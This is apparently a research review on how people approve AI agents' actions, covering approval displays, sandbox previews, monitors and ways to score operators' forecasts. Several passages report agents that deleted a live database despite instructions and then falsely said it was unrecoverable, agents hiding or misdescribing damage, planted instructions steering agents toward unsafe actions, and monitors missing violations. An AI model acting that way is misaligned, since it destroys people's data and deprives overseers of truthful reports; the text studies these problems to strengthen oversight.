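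The ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. A statement of the combined effect appears above the approval buttons and begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The operator can open the recorded events behind that statement. The ledger doesn't mark the action as a violation, so the operator still has to compare it with the restriction. Showing the restriction could help with the failure in Yan's study, where people knew what an action would do but didn't check it against what they had asked for.

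To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
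| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The log contained the same facts as the ledger but listed events in the order they happened. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger's clearest advantage over the log was speed, though the interval for the time saved ran from about a tenth of a second to 11 seconds.

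The ledger gave no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with either display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest showing the chain as a diagram. They call all these analyses exploratory because they didn't register them in advance.

In most workplaces, far fewer than half of an agent's proposals would be violations. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 are, and that people approve at the rates in the study. Operators shown the ledger instead of the short description would refuse about three more unsafe actions and about 58 more legitimate ones. Judging by the median times, they would also spend almost five more hours reviewing. The estimate of 58 is shaky because it depends on a difference of just seven approvals out of 120. People would probably pay less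 attention if violations were rare, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

The volunteers always saw correct statements about consequences, which a real monitor can't guarantee. In a separate test on 120 violating actions, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence about the other six. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with a full record of events and 51 when some events were missing. An operator who sees no warning from such a monitor may conclude that nothing is wrong.

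### Faster checking and the same missed errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer display can make people more confident in their mistakes. In a controlled study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. For half of the tasks, they used an ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the other half, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. They were checking finished work, so the study is only indirect evidence about approvals.

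People who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. Based on the published averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.64 with the old display to 4.82 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

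The green ticks may have contributed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement still got a tick if the agent had wrongly judged it as met. In an earlier round, they tested three ways of summarizing the agent's work with 12 other people, who found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of its steps. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. An approval prompt could mislead operators in the same way if it showed a sensible plan ("find inactive customers, check the dates, delete") instead of the records that would be deleted.

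A display for cryptocurrency wallets had better results. These wallets ask users to sign requests that often look like lines of code. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed some people in plain language what each signature would do. Approvals of a request for unlimited spending fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and approvals of a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. Approvals of a harmless login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so the display didn't simply make people refuse everything.

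The display also labeled each request as low, medium or high risk, and participants mentioned these labels more often than the explanations. Some may have followed the label without understanding the request, which would be dangerous if the label were wrong. The sample size is also in doubt, because Qin and Duan report two groups of 64 but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

### Tying the preview to the action

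An agent is a poor source for a preview of its own actions. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent erased a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then falsely told the user that the data couldn't be restored. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. An agent that doesn't notice damage after causing it is unlikely to describe it accurately in advance, so the preview should come from separate software that records what the agent's commands do.

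An accurate preview is still useless if a different action runs. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software executes. The lecture's remedy is to tie each approval to one exact action. The software calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes, and stores it with the approval. Each approval works only once and expires after a set time, 15 minutes in the lecture's example. Just before the action runs, the software recalculates the fingerprint and checks that the facts the operator relied on still hold. If anything has changed, it asks the operator for approval again. After the action runs, it records the observed effects beside the predicted ones.

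The fingerprint has to cover the list of affected records as well as the command's text. A command to delete customers who haven't logged in for two years will read the same tomorrow, but by then it will match more people than the 12,000 the operator approved.

A display can show operators a different action from the one they are authorizing, as happened in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. On February 21, 2025, staff were making a routine transfer from a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. According to Bybit (2025), an attack "masked the signing interface", and the company lost more than $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers reviewed what looked like an ordinary internal transfer but approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers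 had compromised the computer of a developer at the wallet's provider and used it to change what the signers saw.

The signatures at Bybit were valid for the transaction that ran, so tying approval to the executed action would not have been enough. The display also has to be generated from the same data that the operator is approving. Requiring several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same compromised display. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that, according to Bybit's chief executive, the signers saw a legitimate transaction on screen while the signing device received a malicious one. A signer asked to predict the effects from that screen would have accurately described the routine transfer it showed.

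Rivas and colleagues also fault the signers for approving without carefully checking the data. They recommend signing devices that show each transaction in readable form, so that people can check it even if their laptops are compromised. They add that an internal service could have compared the transaction with the company's rules. Companies that use agents could likewise have important actions described by a second system that neither the agent nor the approval screen controls.

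### Writing a forecast or checking one

Wu and colleagues ran the closest comparison between predicting effects and observing them, although their approver was an AI model. They gave it their 102 tasks with hidden harm and 102 harmless copies with the same request and command. Given only the conversation, the approver let harm through in 18 of the dangerous tasks and blocked 63 of the harmless ones. When a model first predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, harm occurred in four dangerous tasks, but the approver still blocked 63 harmless ones. When the effects were observed in a sandbox, harm occurred in eight dangerous tasks and the approver blocked only one harmless one.

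The predictions caught about as much harm as observation did, but they left the approver too uncertain to allow safe actions. Requiring human operators to predict effects could cause the same problem. An operator who can't rule out a disaster may refuse a harmless command, even though a sandbox run would often show in seconds that it's harmless.

A weaker approver benefited less from seeing observed effects. It blocked far fewer harmless tasks, 4.9% instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. It seems to have become more willing to allow everything. Something similar could happen with operators who don't know a system well, because a list of effects helps them only if they can tell which ones matter.

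Checking a preview is easier than writing a forecast because the preview lists effects the operator might not have thought of. Ericsson's developers mainly left things out of their forecasts, and a list of affected program parts would have given them something to correct. But checking reveals much less about what the operator knows, because someone who has just read "12,000 records" can copy the number into a forecast form without thinking. A form meant to test understanding therefore has to come before the preview.

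Comparing the operator's forecast with the sandbox preview afterward can expose errors in either. The operator may have missed an effect that the sandbox recorded. Or the forecast may include an effect that the preview lacks, such as the loss of records that the company must keep because a customer is in a legal dispute. The software can't list that effect if it has no data about the dispute, and an operator who only checks the preview may never think of it.

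Operators who wrote a forecast for every action would waste time estimating things that software can count more accurately. Their time is better spent forecasting what the preview can't cover, such as delayed effects, changes in other companies' systems and what the records mean to the business. When an operator discovers something like the nightly job, the company can add it to the preview. Every later request to delete records could then include the line "You can restore these until 2 a.m.", so even operators who had never heard of the job would know their deadline.

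Operators would also stop looking up the schedule, so an error in that line could mislead all of them. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that tests whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. In the database example, the false summary might state that the backup keeps a copy for thirty days, with a link to the real schedule beside it.

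## How can the ability to forecast effects be measured?

Before a company relies on operators' forecasts, it has to find out which operators forecast well, and it can't just ask them. In an initial study of 12 coding-agent users by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants accepted plausible results without examining them thoroughly and realized this only later. A proper test needs questions about what an action will change, answers the company can score, and a reliable record of what the action actually does.

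### Writing the questions

Suppose the company with the customer database wants to turn the deletion of 12,000 "unused" records into a test question. Its engineers run the command in a copy of the whole system, including the backup server and the billing software, and compare complete snapshots from before and after. Then they move the copy's clock past two in the morning, and later to the end of the month. They find that the 12,000 records disappear immediately, the backup loses them overnight, and some paying customers never get an invoice.

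A direct question about an effect reveals much of the answer. An operator who reads "Will the backup still contain these records at noon tomorrow?" will check the backup schedule, which they might never have done otherwise. The test should therefore start with a blank list, on which the operator writes everything they expect to change, and ask about specific effects only after the operator submits it. The list shows whether the operator thinks of an effect unprompted, and the later questions show whether they can work it out once it is mentioned.

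The company can score an operator's list of predicted effects on two measures: the share of listed effects that happened and the share of actual effects that the operator listed. It needs both because Ericsson's developers would have scored 100% on the first but only 32% on the second.

The operator gives a probability for each named effect. For an effect's size, a range works better than a single number, for example "between 10,000 and 15,000 records, with 80% confidence". If the operator is well calibrated, about 80% of such ranges will contain the true figure. The operator should also write how to undo the action and by when, because a yes or no on reversibility leaves out any deadline. The change to the customer records, for example, can be undone only until two in the morning.

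The list of questions will miss some effects, so the test can also include the question, "How likely is it that something important will change that you haven't listed?" The engineers can score the answer because their snapshots also record changes that nobody asked about. They can't score effects outside the copy, such as a customer leaving for a competitor after losing their account.

Operators should be allowed to consult any source they have at work, such as the backup settings, the project's files or a colleague in billing. A closed-book test would reward them for remembering a schedule that may change next week rather than for knowing to look it up. The company should withhold only the agent's explanation, and only until the operator submits a forecast. It should also record how long operators take and which sources they open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends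 judging human oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort it takes, and how well things recover afterward. It warns against counting "merely the presence of an approval widget".

If every test question about a mass deletion ends in disaster, operators can pass by predicting disaster whenever they see the word "delete". Test writers can prevent this by writing questions in pairs, with the same command and agent's description but a different fact about the system that changes the outcome. For example, in one version the backup copies the live database every night, and in the other it keeps a dated copy for thirty days. The two versions should appear far apart in the test, and operators get credit only if they are right about both. Someone who gives the same answer to every deletion gets no credit, and someone who answers by tossing a coin gets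 credit for about a quarter of the pairs.

### Scoring a hundred forecasts

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *f* be the operator's forecast probability that an action will do harm, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *y*)² over all the actions, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Operators get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

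Suppose 5 of 100 actions are harmful. An operator who knows only this overall rate can forecast a 5% chance of harm for every action. The errors are 0.95 on the five harmful actions and 0.05 on the other 95, which gives a Brier score of (5 × 0.9025 + 95 × 0.0025) ÷ 100 = 0.0475. That score looks excellent, even though the operator can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

A better operator answers 60% for four of the harmful actions and three of the harmless ones, and 2% for the other 93, one of which is harmful. This operator's score is (4 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.9604 + 92 × 0.0004) ÷ 100 = 0.0272.

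The skill score is calculated by dividing the operator's Brier score by that of the person who always gives the overall rate, then subtracting the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 0.0272 ÷ 0.0475, or about 0.43. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who does no better than the overall rate scores 0. The table adds two operators who each always give the same extreme answer, and it assumes that everyone refuses an action when their forecast is above 50%.

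| Forecasts of harm | Brier score | Skill | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every action | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| 60% for seven actions, 2% for the rest | 0.0272 | 0.43 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 95 |
| 0% for every action | 0.0500 | −0.05 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| 100% for every action | 0.9500 | −19 | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 |

An operator who refuses every action stops all the harmful ones, so a company that measured only how many harmful actions were stopped would give that operator the top score. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of approval screens by reporting the shares of both legitimate and unsafe proposals that people approved.

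Calibration is also easy to misread. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. The better operator is well calibrated, because four of the seven actions rated at 60% were harmful, or 57%, and so was one of the 93 rated at 2%. The person who answers 5% every time is perfectly calibrated, because five of the 100 actions were harmful, but the forecasts are useless because they rate every action the same. Calibration shows whether a company can take an operator's numbers at face value, but not whether the operator can pick out the dangerous actions.

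Brier scores from different tests aren't comparable unless harm is equally common in both. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the proposals were unsafe, so a person who knew only that would have scored 0.25. The volunteers' confidence scored 0.143 with the best screen, which is better than 0.25 even though it is much higher than 0.0475.

### Making severe harm count for more

The Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed disaster equally when the forecasts are off by the same amount. If a company tried to change this by multiplying the penalty by 30 whenever an action turned out to be harmful, it would encourage operators to exaggerate the risk. An operator who believed that an action had a 5% chance of doing harm would get the best expected score by forecasting 61%.

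It's safer to set each question's weight before anyone knows the outcome and apply it whether or not harm follows. The company could adapt a scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file rates 0, deleting rows from a live database rates 7, and an irreversible disaster for the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, rates 10. Honest forecasts still earn the best expected score if every question about the live database counts ten times as much as one about scratch files.

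The company also has to decide how likely harm must be before an operator should refuse. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) discusses a similar choice in testing for syphilis, where missing an infection is 10 to 100 times worse than treating a healthy person, and uses 30 as a representative ratio. If approving a harmful action were also 30 times worse than refusing a harmless one, approving an action with probability *p* of harm would have an expected loss of 30*p*, and refusing it would have an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Refusing would then be better when *p* is above 1 in 31, or about 3.2%.

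At this cutoff, the person who always answers 5% refuses everything, for a loss of 95. The better operator refuses three harmless actions and approves one harmful one, for a loss of 3 + 30 = 33. Approving everything would give a loss of 150. If the better operator had forecast 4% instead of 2% for the 93 actions they approved, their Brier score would barely change, from 0.0272 to 0.0279, but every forecast would be above the cutoff and they would refuse all 100 actions.

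*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains why the ordinary score misses this. Half the expected Brier score equals the average loss from a forecaster's errors over every cutoff from 0 to 100%, all weighted equally. A company that would never wait for a 90% chance of disaster before stepping in has no use for much of that range. The weighted version gives more weight to the cutoffs that matter, here those around 3%, and still rewards honest forecasts.

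### Actions that never run

All these calculations require knowing how each of the 100 actions would turn out. In ordinary work, the operator refuses some of the actions, and nobody sees what the refused ones would have done.

This can make a good operator look incompetent. If the better operator refuses the seven actions rated at 60%, the company's records will contain outcomes only for the other 93, so the forecasts that showed the operator's ability can't be scored. The operator rated all 93 at 2%, and one was harmful. Compared with someone who always forecast the rate among those 93, about 1.1%, the operator has a skill slightly below zero.

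Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether borrowers repaid the loans its officers approved, but had no repayment data for applicants they rejected. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, estimates of a quicker test's accuracy can be wrong.

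Refusals also give operators a way to hide bad forecasts. An operator who isn't sure about a command can write "95% chance of disaster" and refuse it, and nobody can prove them wrong because the command never runs. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several options and a manager then picks one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast, experts may gain by lying, whatever scoring rule the manager uses.

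One solution is to leave part of the decision to chance, so that every option has some probability of being chosen, and to adjust the forecast scores for those probabilities. For an agent, this would mean occasionally running a command that the operator expects to destroy data. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest having experts instead forecast something the manager can observe regardless of the decision, such as the manager's own independent evidence about an option. They tested this only in simulations. Companies that use agents could have operators forecast what a command will do in a sandbox, where the company can run it even if the operators refuse to authorize it.

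A sandbox run needs the right starting point, because many effects depend on what the agent did earlier. Replay software provides one by saving the agent's session up to the approval prompt and restarting it from there as often as needed. To test their monitor, Hossain and colleagues replayed the same session to its first critical step, then approved everything in one copy and blocked the actions the monitor flagged in the other. In the copies that approved everything, one agent proposed an unsafe action in 58 of 120 runs with planted instructions, but an unsafe effect followed in only 52. Labeling every unsafe proposal as harmful would have counted harm in six runs where none occurred.

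Sandboxes and replays still miss whatever the copy leaves out, such as the nightly job if the engineers forget to include it. A randomized trial can compare groups of operators without needing the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail decisions. In a version for agents, two groups of operators might each receive 100,000 actions from the same source, with only one group required to write forecasts. Suppose harmful actions get through 400 times in the group without forecasts and 250 times in the other. Because both groups should have received about the same number of harmful actions, the forecasting group must have stopped about 150 more. If it also refused 2,000 more actions in total, about 1,850 of those refusals were mistakes.

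The method doesn't require knowing which refused actions were harmful, so it doesn't score individual operators. It also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next case, which is doubtful for agents. After a refusal, an agent often tries something else, which may be more dangerous.

### Planting known dangers

Even with complete records, ordinary work contains too few harmful actions to judge one person. The better operator caught four out of five, or 80%, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 38% to 96% for that operator's true rate. The operator could be missing most harmful actions or hardly any. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%, but if one action in a thousand is harmful, an operator would have to review about 100,000 actions to see 100 harmful ones.

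In a seeded test, a company shows the operator a harmful action whose outcome it already knows, even if the operator refuses it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for the staff of AI companies who approve major decisions, such as deploying a new model. The companies would report the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that their staff overrule. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers. They write that no company has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back up its automated monitors.

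The company can test whether operators notice a danger that is visible in the command by changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did in its trial. To test whether they would discover something like the nightly job, it also has to plant the surrounding facts, including a backup schedule that operators can find. If an operator approves a seeded action, the software should block it and show a notice that it was a test.

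Airports have far more experience with planted tests. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. When the security officer notices something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it planted the item. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system was set to plant an item in 2.9% of bags.

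Officers who spotted more planted images also caught more smuggled items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer one standard deviation above average on the images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The images were easier to detect than real items, so an officer who detects 90% of them will probably detect a smaller share of real threats.

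Ranking officers dependably takes many images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per officer at the start of the study and 728 at the end, more than any officer saw in that final half-year.

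The number rose because officers got better at the test. Once most were catching more than 90% of the images, their scores were too close to distinguish them well. They may have become more skilled, or they may have recognized the images, since the airport replaced as little as a tenth of its collection each year. Earlier researchers found that officers considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Buser and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the easiest images. They also had no usable data on false alarms, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score.

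On these figures, a company that shows its operators few prompts may be unable to test each operator well. An operator who answers 20 prompts a day sees 2,400 in half a year (120 working days). If 2.9% were seeded, about 70 would be tests, too few even for a reliability of 0.7 if approvals are like X-ray images in this respect. The company could learn how well its operators do as a group but would need separate test sessions to judge individuals. People who know they are in a test session may be more careful than usual, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that even hidden tests probably overstate real detection, because people act differently when they suspect a test.

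Feedback can also mislead operators. Buser and colleagues note that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it planted nothing. An operator who refuses a dangerous command and then reads "This was not a test" might make the same mistake and approve the command. The message should tell operators to find out what the command would do.

### Does a good forecaster make better decisions?

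A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with the decisions it was supposed to represent. Both online experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content was above a certain level. In one, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

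To explain a decision, the AI showed either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. People who predicted the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but the choice of explanation mattered when people made real decisions. When the AI was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists of ingredients. Photographs can make the AI's mistake easy to see, for example when sweet potato fries appear beside a plate of churros.

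People's preferences were also misleading. Those predicting the AI trusted it more when its explanations used photographs, while those making decisions trusted it more when the explanations used ingredients, which left them worse at catching its errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The prediction task may have failed because it forced people to study the explanations, which people making decisions could ignore. In a smaller study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder. A forecasting test could also make operators think harder than usual. An operator may carefully trace every effect when a form requires it, then approve the next forty prompts without reading them. The company's safety depends on what operators usually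 do, which a test of what they can do would not measure.

This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that forecasting tests are worthless. Participants predicted an AI's answer, not the effects of an action. The two experiments also recruited different people, so they don't show whether individuals who predict well also decide well. The airport study did test individuals and found the planted images useful. But spotting a planted knife is almost the same task as spotting a real one. Forecasting a command's effects is only part of deciding whether to allow it, as the lounge passes in Yan's study illustrate.

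### A study that could link forecasts to approvals

To find out whether the test identifies safer operators, researchers would have to measure the same people's forecasts and later approvals. They could recruit people who already approve agents' actions at work and give them a week to learn a realistic copy of a company's system. The participants would then take a forecasting test with paired questions. A few weeks later, they would each answer 1,000 approval prompts over several days, without being asked for forecasts. The researchers would plant ten harmful actions among the prompts. At 20 seconds a prompt, each person would need between five and six hours.

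The main results would be the share of seeded actions that good and poor forecasters approve and the share of harmless actions they refuse. Suppose the worse half of forecasters approves 50% of the seeded actions and the better half approves 35%. A study with about 95 operators would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference if each person's ten decisions are moderately correlated (0.2). Different people should write the test questions and the seeded actions, so that operators can't do well on both just by recognizing one author's tricks.

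Operators who forecast well might approve fewer harmful actions merely because they are more experienced or more cautious. Researchers should therefore also record each operator's experience, reading time and score on a short factual quiz about the system, such as ten questions on backups and access rights. If the quiz predicts unsafe approvals as well as the forecasting test does, a company should use the quiz because it is far cheaper.

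To test whether writing forecasts changes decisions, the researchers could randomly assign another group of operators to approve actions as usual, write a forecast first, or wait for as long as a forecast takes. The waiting group is needed because writing a forecast also means spending more time on the prompt, which might help by itself. At a minute each, forecasts for all 1,000 prompts would take almost 17 hours, so the forecast requirement should cover only about 100 consequential actions, including the ten seeded ones. The researchers should also give some operators one seeded action in ten and others one in a hundred, since people may take forecasting more seriously when danger is common.

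If the results show that good forecasters approve less harm but that writing forecasts doesn't change operators' decisions, a company should test operators once and not require forecasts in their daily work. If writing forecasts helps all operators equally, the company should require forecasts for serious actions and skip the test.

Hossain and colleagues may already have data for an easier first test. Their 80 volunteers answered comprehension questions and decided whether to approve proposals, but the published results compare the four screens, not individuals. Someone could check whether, among people who used the same screen, those who understood more also approved fewer unsafe proposals. With 20 people per screen and six unsafe proposals each, this test would detect only a strong relationship.

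## Can the ability be trained, and does it last?

Training might help operators who do badly on a forecasting test, but there seems to be no published trial of training people to forecast the effects of an agent's actions. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of world events, where an hour or less of instruction made people somewhat more accurate for months.

### A short course in forecasting

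In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament for five university-based groups. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. One group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

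In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. Some got no training, while others spent about 45 minutes on one of two courses. The probability course taught people to start from a set of similar past cases (a reference class) and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

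The table shows average first-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. The tournament used the original form of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario course | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
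| Alone, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team, probability course | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The probability course improved the middle-period score of people working alone by 10%. The project trained forecasters for two more years, and over the four years they scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. The advantage lasted to the end of each season, eight or nine months after the course. But the project gave the course at the start of every season, and Mellers and colleagues let people reread the material whenever they liked, so nobody knows how long the benefit of one session would last without a refresher.

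Having more information was associated with a much larger improvement than training was. Untrained people working alone improved their scores from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last, partly because they had seen more news and less time remained for surprises. An operator would probably gain more from looking up the backup schedule than from a lesson on overconfidence.

The lesson could still help with things that nobody can look up. If the company had to restore records after five of its last 50 bulk deletions, 10% is a better first estimate of the risk than a feeling that this deletion looks fine. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used, and the forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases were more accurate. The forecasters chose when to make these comparisons, though, so the comparisons may not explain all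 of the difference in accuracy.

Taking part in an earlier season didn't reliably make people better. People who revised their forecasts on a question more often were more accurate, but this may be because diligent people revise more. Picking good forecasters also worked. Mellers and colleagues put the best 60 from the first year into elite teams, which scored 0.19 in the middle period of the second year, compared with 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams (lower is better). If the 60 had only been lucky, their scores should have slipped back toward the average. Some of their lead may have come from working with each other.

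All these forecasters answered questions that somebody else had written, each with a deadline and a clear test of what counted as a yes. The course therefore provides no evidence on whether people can be taught to think of effects nobody has asked about, and missing such effects was the main weakness of Ericsson's developers.

### Why weather forecasters learn

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who state probabilities well. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) summarize American programs in which forecasters gave their own probabilities, and conclude that they could give well-calibrated ones.

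The usual explanation is feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review research on chess players, doctors, firefighters and others, and conclude that experience produces expertise only if the task is predictable and people get immediate, accurate feedback. Someone who forecasts the next day's rain every day finds out within a day whether each forecast was right, and the forecasts don't affect the rain.

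Even so, forecasters are well calibrated for some kinds of prediction and poorly calibrated for others, according to *Meteorologists are epistemically rational*, a forum discussion. For example, The Weather Channel's near-term rain forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated over 14 months at 42 places in the United States, but its forecasts for more than six days ahead were not.

Ordinary work probably makes operators good at predicting an action's direct effects but teaches them little about its consequences. If an action deletes 12,000 customer records, the operator sees them disappear within seconds. The missing invoices come to light weeks later, and the complaint goes to billing. Operators also rarely see harm, and they get no feedback on commands they refuse. Most never state a prediction, so they have nothing to compare with the outcome.

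People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens "wicked", and gives the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling these patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, an operator who approves twenty bulk deletions may wrongly conclude that they are safe if the complaints go to another department.

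What people learn in one field tends not to transfer to others. Chess masters can recall a position from a real game after a brief look, but do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. An operator who knows one company's database by heart may have to start again at the next company. Larrick and Feiler add that people stop improving unless the practice gets harder or more varied, so approving ten thousand file listings may only make an operator faster at approving file listings.

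### Teaching people where an AI fails

Most studies of how people work with AI give participants almost no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed 74 studies that compared people, an AI and the two together. The typical study had one session, 30 tasks and no practice, and only ten gave any participants the right answer after each task.

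When people got explanations from the AI but never learned the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people got both explanations and answers, the pair did better by 0.30, but the interval was wide (0.18 worse to 0.48 better). None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. Still, it suggests one reason explanations so often fail to help, which is that people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out when one was wrong.

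A more direct approach is to tell people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and were then asked again. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

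The test was easy because the questions were the same both times and there was no untrained group for comparison. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. The teaching backfired in four subject areas. On moral scenarios, accuracy at anticipating failure fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people matched the questions to descriptions that didn't fit them. An operator who has learned that "cleanup commands are risky" could make the same mistake, worrying about a harmless cleanup command but not about a dangerous command with a different name.

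Stringham and colleagues also propose a way to choose which weaknesses to teach. A pattern's coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within it, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. They looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the model is wrong at least one time in three. The cutoff would have to be far lower for agent actions, because a kind of command that destroys data one time in fifty is worth teaching operators about.

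On the same 4,900 school mathematics problems, five patterns met that cutoff for GPT-3.5, but only one did for the newer GPT-4o. So at least four of the five lessons about GPT-3.5 would have been out of date for GPT-4o.

Simply seeing an AI make mistakes may teach people how much to trust it without teaching them where to expect errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 people in which an AI's error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50% on either easy or hard diagram tasks. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

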